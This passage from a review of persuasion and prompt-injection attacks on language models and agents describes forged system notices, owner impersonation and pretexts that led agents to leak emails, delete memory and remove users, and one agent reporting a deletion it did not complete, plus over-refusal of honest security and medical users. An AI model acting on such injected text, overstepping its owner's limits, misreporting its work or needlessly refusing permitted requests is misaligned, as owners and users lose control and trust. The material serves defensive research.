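| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Insists on a reply containing only the menu | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because most attacks combine classes.

PIAtlas classifies a false claim of authority by its form. An outsider who claims in an ordinary sentence to be the head chef is using social engineering, while one who puts the claim inside an imitation system message is using structural spoofing. The difference matters to developers because software can strip or mark a counterfeit format but can't pick out an ordinary sentence that way. PIAtlas also separates pretexts from fiction, which the Sapienza researchers had grouped together. It classes a false real-world purpose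 as social engineering and an invented world as scenario framing.

Social engineering is more than twice as common in the competition as in the benchmarks, which suggests that people turn to it when they face a working defence. The percentages include failed attempts, so they don't show that it helped. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions from this competition and another one succeeded. Email may also encourage pretexts, because senders normally say who they are and why they are writing.

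Scenario framing dominated the published jailbreak templates but appears in only 4% of the competition attacks. A likely reason is that a story is a good way to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, since the text is just as useful inside the story, but an attacker who wants an agent to send a real email gains nothing if the email is sent only in the story.

Damianakis and Psounis found no social engineering in ASB or InjecAgent, two common benchmarks for agents, but found it in 89% of the attack templates in a third, AgentDojo. Scores on ASB and InjecAgent therefore don't measure how an agent handles a false identity.

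They also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All 13 involved a direct instruction, five involved structural spoofing and two involved social engineering. In many of them, the decisive step was getting the text in front of the agent, for example by hiding it in a comment that people don't see. The sample is small and biased towards agents connected to other software, but in most of these incidents the attackers evidently didn't need to give the agent a reason to comply.

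PIAtlas describes how an attack is worded but can't establish why it worked. For instance, it classifies Crescendo's gradual escalation under commitment, but the escalation might instead work because the model's earlier replies serve as examples.

### Fake awards and fake orders in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft directly compared psychological manipulation with prompt injection. They built a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants and contractors. The shopping agent searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

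For the manipulation test, a business could put one of five kinds of text into its own description:

- authority, in the form of invented awards and certificates
- social proof, in the form of invented reviews and customer numbers
- loss aversion, meaning warnings that customers risked food poisoning or wasted money elsewhere
- a basic prompt injection that posed as a system instruction to choose this business
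- a strong prompt injection that posed as an emergency notice about the competitors

An honest description served as the control. The researchers ran each condition five times and counted how many of a possible three payments went to the manipulative business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the five manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the psychological tactics well, typically averaging less than one payment to the manipulative business, though Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market under the strong injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, often sending all their payments to the manipulative business under prompt injection. Invented credentials and popularity also drew extra payments, particularly from the two open models.

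Forged orders generally worked better than psychological appeals on the vulnerable models. They probably worked through instruction-following, because the model treated part of an advertisement as a command. The strong injection is harder to classify because it combined a forged notice with accusations that the competitors had caused illness and committed fraud, which appealed to the same kind of fear as the loss-aversion text. The experiment did not test these accusations without the forged notice.

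Choosing a restaurant because of its fake awards doesn't necessarily show deference to authority either. A restaurant with a real award probably is better than one without, and the shopping agent had no way to check the award, so an agent that preferred that restaurant may have been using the information sensibly. Repeating the test with equally impressive but irrelevant credentials, such as a prize for the restaurant's car park, would help to distinguish deference from sensible use of the information.

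Some apparent resistance was simply incompetence. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, made few payments to manipulative businesses because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

Even the capable models could be exploited without deception, because every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business 10 to 30 times a slower rival's chance of being chosen, a larger effect than any other competitive factor they measured. At least with these 2025 models, a dishonest restaurant would have gained more from replying faster than from posting fake reviews.

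### Twenty researchers against six agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), people talked to agents directly for two weeks and changed their approach as they went, whereas the market's agents dealt with adverts written in advance. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, tools and a lasting memory. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, a place on a Discord server and its own virtual computer, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

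Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave. They wanted to show that a failure could happen, which takes only one example. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so the study gives no success rates.

The table covers the cases that involve false identities, pretexts or social pressure. The last column is a judgment based on the published accounts, because none of the cases had a control.

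| What an outsider did | Outcome | What probably did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Doug and Mira for routine work on their owner's files | They did most of it | Plain instruction-following |
| Accused Ash of a privacy breach and said time was short | Ash sent a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine unrelated to him | Instruction-following, perhaps helped by pressure |
| Told Jarvis about an invented project with a deadline | Jarvis sent emails containing planted bank and identity details | A pretext, with no check on permission |
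| Rejected each of Ash's attempts to make amends | Ash deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server | Persuasion |
| Contacted Ash in a new channel under the owner's name | Ash deleted its memory and settings files and changed who controlled it | A missing identity check |
| Posed as the owner and reported a false emergency | Ash emailed false accusations about someone to its contacts | A missing identity check |
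| Proposed a shared rulebook to Ash, then added harmful rules | Ash removed people from the server | Instruction-following, after a friendly proposal |
| Forged system tags and settings | The agent refused | Nothing worked |
| Flattered an agent and challenged it to forge a sender's address | The agent refused | Nothing worked |
| Told Doug and Mira that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts | Both refused | Nothing worked |

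Doug and Mira's behaviour shows why tests of agents, like tests of chatbots, need a bare request as a baseline. They listed folders, moved files and passed on data for people who had no connection with their owner and gave no good reason, as long as the request didn't look harmful. If an outsider had also claimed to be from IT support, that pretext would have seemed to be why the agent complied.

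The same doubt applies to the 124 emails. The man who got them complained, blamed Ash and cited a deadline, but he finished with a precise, ordinary-sounding request for a list in a particular format. Nobody tried that request by itself, and Ash ran on a different model from Doug and Mira, so their behaviour doesn't show what Ash would have done without the pressure.

The wording of the request seems to have mattered more than the false project in Jarvis's case. Jarvis refused to give out the identity number when the outsider asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the whole email containing it. The agent reacted to sensitive words in the request but didn't notice that its reply contained sensitive information. An employee might make the same mistake by forwarding a long thread without reading all of it.

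### Guilt, and its limits

The strongest evidence for persuasion is a case in which Ash had committed a real offence by publishing a post that named six researchers without asking them. One of them complained that this violated his privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, but he rejected that as inadequate. Over the following exchanges, Ash removed all the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed him what it had deleted and finally agreed to leave the server.

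Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. Ash kept looking for a larger remedy because the researcher dismissed each one as too small, and it never assessed whether his demands had become unreasonable.

Ash may instead have been going along with whoever had spoken last. After more than an hour of promising to leave, it agreed at once to stay when its owner told it that this was Ash's own server. But obedience doesn't fully explain its behavior, because Ash refused to delete its main memory file altogether, even when the researcher made that a condition of forgiveness and another agent argued for it. The reproaches probably had an effect, but to measure it, someone would have to make the same series of demands politely, without any grievance.

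Ash also did not fully carry out its concessions. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied whenever someone new wrote to it. In a separate case, Ash agreed to delete an email containing an outsider's secret. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported success, while the message remained on the provider's server. A judge model given only Ash's replies would have recorded full compliance in both cases, so studies of agents have to check what actually changed.

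### The wrong owner

Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner of Ash, an AI agent, before one succeeded. Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent number. This researcher first changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where he had already made suspicious requests. Ash detected that the number didn't match and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted him as the owner based on his display name and writing style.

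The impostor used a pretext but hardly any persuasion, and he didn't need a moving story or a show of expertise. Ash failed because it had compared account numbers in one place a short time before but omitted that check in another. The false emergency relied on the same gap, and urgency may have added nothing because Ash took the sender for its owner.

The agents Doug and Mira were more careful about a man who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and saying that a thief controlled the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both recognised this as a familiar kind of fraud. They asked their owner on Discord to confirm his identity, and he did. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, because a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The two agents also cited each other's agreement as reassurance, although both relied on the same account.

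The criticism is fair, but it's hard to see what else the agents could have done. They had no independent way to reach their owner, and trusting the established account over a stranger's email is a reasonable default. That default would hurt an owner who really had lost his accounts, because Doug and Mira rejected every other form of proof the man offered.

The forged tags failed for a better reason. An outsider tried more than a dozen variations on system tags and settings that supposedly turned off the agent's restrictions, some combined with role-play. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and judged the request by its content, which was plainly harmful. The result doesn't show how it would have handled a forged tag on an innocent-looking request, the kind that Doug and Mira granted without any tag.

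Single cases like these also don't reliably show how a model will behave. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and when the same researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused but Mira agreed. The two later discussed the requests. Doug warned that the request fitted a pattern of social engineering, and Mira promised to refuse such requests from that person in future. The warning made Mira safer, but it also shows that a message from one agent can change how another behaves.

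### One agent pressing another

Boots tested that kind of influence in controlled experiments. An agent prepares a short factual brief about an event or a resource with help from other agents. One of these helpers is hostile and urges the first agent to release the brief outside the organisation, which the user has not approved. The hostile agent's identity is genuine and the system has authenticated it, so a missing identity check can't explain any failure. Every agent ran on the small open model Qwen3-4B.

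The main comparison tests the effect of commitment. The agent first agreed to prepare a brief with proper sources. Later, the hostile agent asked for the brief to be released, and in half the trials it also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. Each version ran 60 times. Boots added two conditions, one with no earlier exchange and one in which the agent had only acknowledged a message.

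| Condition | Runs with an unauthorised request for release | Runs that completed the required work |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agreement, not cited | 26 of 60 (43.3%) | 60 of 60 |
| Earlier agreement, cited as a reason | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 60 of 60 |
| No earlier exchange | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Acknowledgement only | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Of the 60 matched pairs, 32 went from no unauthorised request to at least one when the hostile agent cited the agreement, and none went the other way. The agent's facts stayed correct throughout. This comparison improves on the Wharton group's commitment prompts, where only the persuasive version included an earlier question and answer. Here both versions had the same history, so the increase can't be due to the earlier reply serving as an example.

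The control has a flaw, though. In the pair of messages that Boots published, the version without the appeal asks the agent to review the proposal "on its merits", and the appeal replaces that sentence in the other version. Some of the 53-point difference may therefore come from removing that request. Testing a third version with neither sentence would show how much.

When there was no earlier exchange, and so no agreement to honour, the agent asked for release every time. The agreement included a promise to mark claims as verified only with supporting records, and making that promise may have made the agent more cautious. If so, citing the agreement mostly undid caution that the agreement had created. Boots points out that this comparison changes the whole earlier conversation, so it can't isolate the effect of appealing to the agreement, but it does count against the simple explanation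 that a small commitment made an otherwise careful agent reckless.

The agent made the fewest unauthorised requests in the acknowledgement condition because, like the shopping agent that couldn't pay, it failed at its task. It never asked for the research and checking that the job required, and in 38 of the 60 runs it marked unsupported claims as verified.

Claiming authority had no measurable effect. When a supporting record was missing, the agent never marked the claim as verified, whether or not the hostile agent called itself the verification coordinator. When permission was missing, the agent asked for release in all 60 runs with the title and all 60 without it. The permission test is weak evidence about deference to authority, because plain instruction-following already produced the request in every run without the title, so the rate couldn't rise. In the missing-record test, the title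 could have raised the rate from zero but didn't, although 60 runs without a failure don't show that the model is immune.

The user's agent had to interpret the hostile agent's claims to be sincere, senior or owed a favour, and it often requested something its user had never allowed, even though it had accurate information about who was speaking. None of these requests led to a release, because separate software compared each one with the user's actual permissions and blocked it, without having to evaluate the hostile agent's claims.

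## Defences against persuasion and what they cost

Boots's software could block the hostile agent because the user had already specified what her agent could release. A public chatbot has no such list for most requests, so its developer has to make the model harder to sway or add a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Researchers have tried both since 2023, and most of their methods also have drawbacks for honest users.

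### Filters, rewording and summaries

Many early defences relied on attacks looking strange. Attack strings found by automated search are gibberish, so a filter can catch them by measuring how badly a language model predicts the text. Zeng and colleagues left such filters out of their tests because persuasive prompts are fluent English and would pass.

They tested five other detectors on the prompts from their second experiment, which allowed up to 400 attempts per request. Four of these detectors delete or change random parts of a prompt and check whether the model's reply changes. This can expose a string found by computer search, which tends to fail once a few characters are different, but a plea keeps its meaning despite a typing error. On GPT-4, the five detectors lowered the success rate only from 92% to between 80% and 88%.

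Altering the prompt before it reached the model worked somewhat better. One method breaks words into unusual pieces, and another rewords the whole prompt. Rewording cut the attack's success rate to 60% on GPT-4 and 34% on Llama 2. The limited improvement makes sense, because a reworded plea still contains the same reasons. Zeng and colleagues stress that 60% is higher than the 54% that PAIR, the best rival attack, achieved on GPT-4 with no defence. But PAIR had only 120 attempts per request, so the comparison makes the defence look worse than it was.

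They then designed three defences of their own. The simplest adds a sentence to the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, telling the model that "you are not easily persuaded, and you know what is right and wrong". In the other two, a second model summarises each message, and the chatbot receives only the summary. One uses GPT-4 as the summariser. The other uses a copy of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained on persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them, along with some harmless prompts.

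| Defence | Success on Llama 2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Breaking up words | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Rewording | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by the trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

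The last column gives scores out of ten on MT-bench, a set of everyday questions that a judge model marks. (The paper's table attributes these scores to GPT-4, while its text seems to attribute them to GPT-3.5.)

Suppose a user tells the newspaper's chatbot that today's crossword answers would cheer up her father in hospital. The summariser passes on only the request for the answers, and the chatbot refuses it as usual. Summarising also makes ordinary answers worse because it drops details that a long request needs. It would drop honest reasons too, so if a nurse explained that a patient had swallowed too many tablets, the model would receive only a question about overdoses. MT-bench doesn't test requests like hers, so the fall from 8.97 to 6.65 doesn't include this loss.

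The 2% is probably too low as well, because an attacker who knew about the summariser would write different prompts. Zeng and colleagues tested the defences on prompts they had written before the defences existed, and they had trained the summariser on prompts made in much the same way.

The defences also worked against attacks that contain no recognisable persuasion. Adding the instruction cut the success rate of GCG, which finds its attack strings by computer search, from 86% to zero on GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, and that GCG's strings may persuade a model in a way people can't read. A simpler explanation is that half of the instruction is about right and wrong, and such a reminder could help against any attack. Testing each half separately would show which one lowered the success rate. The summarisers' results don't support the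 persuasion theory either, because a summary leaves out both gibberish and pleas.

### Training a model to hold its ground

A more thorough defence would change the model itself by removing persuasive text from its pre-training data. Zeng and colleagues considered this but doubted that it was practical. The word "persuasion" alone appears more than 1.5 million times in one widely used collection of web text, and people persuade each other in almost every kind of writing. A model that had never encountered persuasion would probably be much less useful.

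Developers can train a model on persuasive attacks, with refusal as the correct reply. The model should then refuse similar prompts, but it is uncertain how well it will resist unfamiliar appeals. The training examples also need to include requests from honest people who explain why they are asking. Otherwise the model could learn to treat any explanation as a sign of an attack.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured this kind of overcorrection with trivia questions. They had two small models debate each question, with instructions to argue by logic, emotion or credibility, and to be either receptive or resistant. At each turn they generated several alternative replies, continued the debate from each one, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. They then trained models to prefer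 the higher-scoring replies, one using only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another using only examples of accepting a right one, and a third using an equal mix.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct answer when the other speaker argued for a wrong answer or a right one.

| Training | Other speaker is wrong | Other speaker is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
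| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training a model only to resist persuasion nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers in this test, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

The resist-only model was the worst overall, but it looked best in a separate test that measured only resistance. In that test, an opponent argued for false claims over several rounds. The untrained model adopted them 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. When a user just asked "Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The resist-only model hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy had started at only 43.9%.

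Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a smaller balanced model change its answer. It switched when it had assigned a low probability to its own answer and a high one to the alternative, and the apparent confidence of the two speakers made no significant difference. A good listener should behave this way, but the behaviour is hard to transfer to jailbreaks. A model may well have learned in training who scored in the 1966 World Cup final, but it has learned nothing about whether the person typing is a nurse, so it has no comparable way to judge her claim. The study didn't test harmful requests, and its main lesson for refusal training is that developers should measure both kinds of error. The researchers warn that making a model harder to persuade could also make it harder to control.

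Some developers train models to reason about a written policy before they answer. In principle, this helps a model separate the request from the persuasive appeal around it, but it makes replies slower and more expensive. Reasoning alone didn't protect the models in the main Wharton study from subtle appeals, though that experiment didn't test reasoning about a policy. Any policy that gives professionals more latitude also requires the model to decide who is a professional.

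### Judging the content whatever the framing

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are separate models that sort text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to keep chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

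The classifiers learned from examples that language models generated using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. The models generated questions and answers in each category, then produced versions in other languages, in different words and inside known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's message. The other scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold.

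Checking the model's replies is well suited to defending against persuasion, because a pretext changes the request but not what a forbidden answer contains. If the newspaper checked every reply against the completed grid, the chatbot couldn't reveal the answers, however moving the story about the hospital. Checking only the request is weaker, which may be why Llama Guard 3 missed so many persuasive prompts.

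Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence, with rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field, because an attacker with no expertise would need answers at many steps. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

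The prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests, so the researchers built a more selective version. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it hadn't trained on, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, not this version, though people often cite the two sets of results together.

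Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that red-teamers could sometimes defeat this design because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. They replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, they then added a smaller first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to the chatbot's internal states.

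An attack counted as a serious failure of the defence if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Normal traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
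| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

It is clear that the cost fell, but less clear that the final version is the most secure. At the failure rate of the separate checks, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 failures on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The systems also protected different chatbots, and the rewards and questions changed over time. In about 1,700 hours of trying, no single attack on the final version got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. Participants in the bounty programme also found no jailbreak that fully defeated the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

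These totals cover every kind of jailbreak, so they don't show how well the classifiers handle persuasion. A classifier that reads the whole exchange also reads the user's appeal, which could affect its output. The probe may have a similar weakness, because Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewrites sometimes made a model's internal states look harmless. However, the probe keeps running while the chatbot writes, so it could still detect a harmful answer.

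A more serious limit of classifiers that ignore framing is that they suit only some subjects. Almost nobody needs a chatbot's help to make a chemical weapon, so a developer loses little by ignoring who is asking. But many people have good reasons to ask about drug overdoses or malicious software, and on those subjects the framing is the main thing that separates a good request from a bad one.

### Recognising the tactic

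A detector could look for manipulation instead of dangerous content. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful attacks in their Rome challenge and asked whether each user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks. When the researchers added their taxonomy of techniques to its instructions, it recognised 78.0%, including 13 attacks it had previously missed, but it missed two it had previously recognised.

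The improvement on these conversations is real, but all 91 were attacks, so a detector that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 tell attackers from honest users, or it may only have made the model more likely to flag anyone. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks because false alarms only block harmless prompts.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are attacks and a detector catches eight of them. If it also flags 1% of the honest conversations, it will stop about 100 honest users, roughly 93% of everyone it stops.

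GPT-5 was much worse at saying which tactic an attacker had used. In a second test, it saw the conversation up to the final reply and had to name the techniques likely to succeed. On average, it found 22% of the broad families that the researchers had labelled, and 26% with the taxonomy. This was difficult partly because attackers combine techniques and the categories overlap. Even so, it seems that GPT-5 could often notice an attack without being able to identify the tactic, which is more encouraging for detectors than for defences that depend on naming the tactic.

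Better recognition of persuasion would mostly help against crude pressure. Attackers can write appeals that don't stand out, as the Wharton group did. Faced with a detector trained on known tactics, they would make their wording more and more like an ordinary message.

In the extreme case, a message contains no persuasion tactic to recognise. "I'm a nurse on a poisons ward" is a plain statement, and its wording is the same whether it's true or false.

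### Honest users in the averages

Security staff face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may want to repair the software or break into it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder.

A writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to explain how a piece of malware stole data from Claude Code users. A safety check blocked the request. The refusal wasn't absurd, since a thief might ask for the same explanation, but it was the wrong decision for someone trying to protect those users. This is one person's account, partly from memory.

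Published refusal rates are a poor measure of how often this happens. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, but this is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous chemistry. If chemists sent one request in 1,000 and the classifier flagged nobody else, a 0.05% rate would mean that half of the chemists' requests were refused. The true share is probably much lower, since some of the flagged requests must come from attackers and from people in other fields. Still, a small group could be refused often without raising the average much, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their other classifiers did.

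A useful measurement would count how many real questions from nurses, chemists and security staff the system refuses. It would also compare the system's responses to each question with and without the user's true profession stated. If a defence against false credentials makes the model discount all credentials, that comparison will show it, whereas a score on everyday questions probably won't.

### Checking identity outside the conversation

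An accounts clerk can guard against an impostor on the phone by calling back on the number in the company directory, because the caller can't choose who answers it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to apply the same principle to security work by checking some users' identities outside the chat.

OpenAI opened its programme as a pilot in February. In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). People who pass an identity check get fewer refusals on security questions. Those who provide more evidence about their work can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

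According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic began in April by giving its strongest model to a few organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair weaknesses before similar models reached everyone else. Anthropic also blocks some legitimate but risky security work by default. People can apply to have those blocks relaxed through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October 2026.

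| Level | Intended for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Firms and teams that test defences by attacking them with permission | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Teams that test systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

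An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its business registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Knowing who users are doesn't establish that they have permission to test a system. For its Red Team level, Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the team's word that this happens.

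A clerk who calls back checks a single request, while a laboratory running one of these programmes checks a person or a firm and then relaxes its safeguards for many requests. An approved user might misuse that access, or someone might steal the account. Anthropic therefore requires strong login security, usually keeps records of what members do, and can withdraw access. It bans some activities at every level, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't see who is using them or why.

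Vetting makes a persuasive message less useful, because no story told in the chat will move a user to a higher access level. The model can still make mistakes within a level, and vetting gives fraudsters a reason to deceive the people who review applications or hold approved accounts. Those people can at least ask for documents and take a day to check them.

Applying takes honest users time and paperwork, and they have to give up some privacy. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's two higher levels, and people on its free plan can't apply at all. Anthropic tells approved members that its classifiers may still block work their level allows. Both programmes are for security work, so the nurse and the chemist can't use them. Many countries keep public registers of nurses, which would make a similar scheme for medicine possible, but a nurse treating a poisoned patient can't wait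 two days for a decision.
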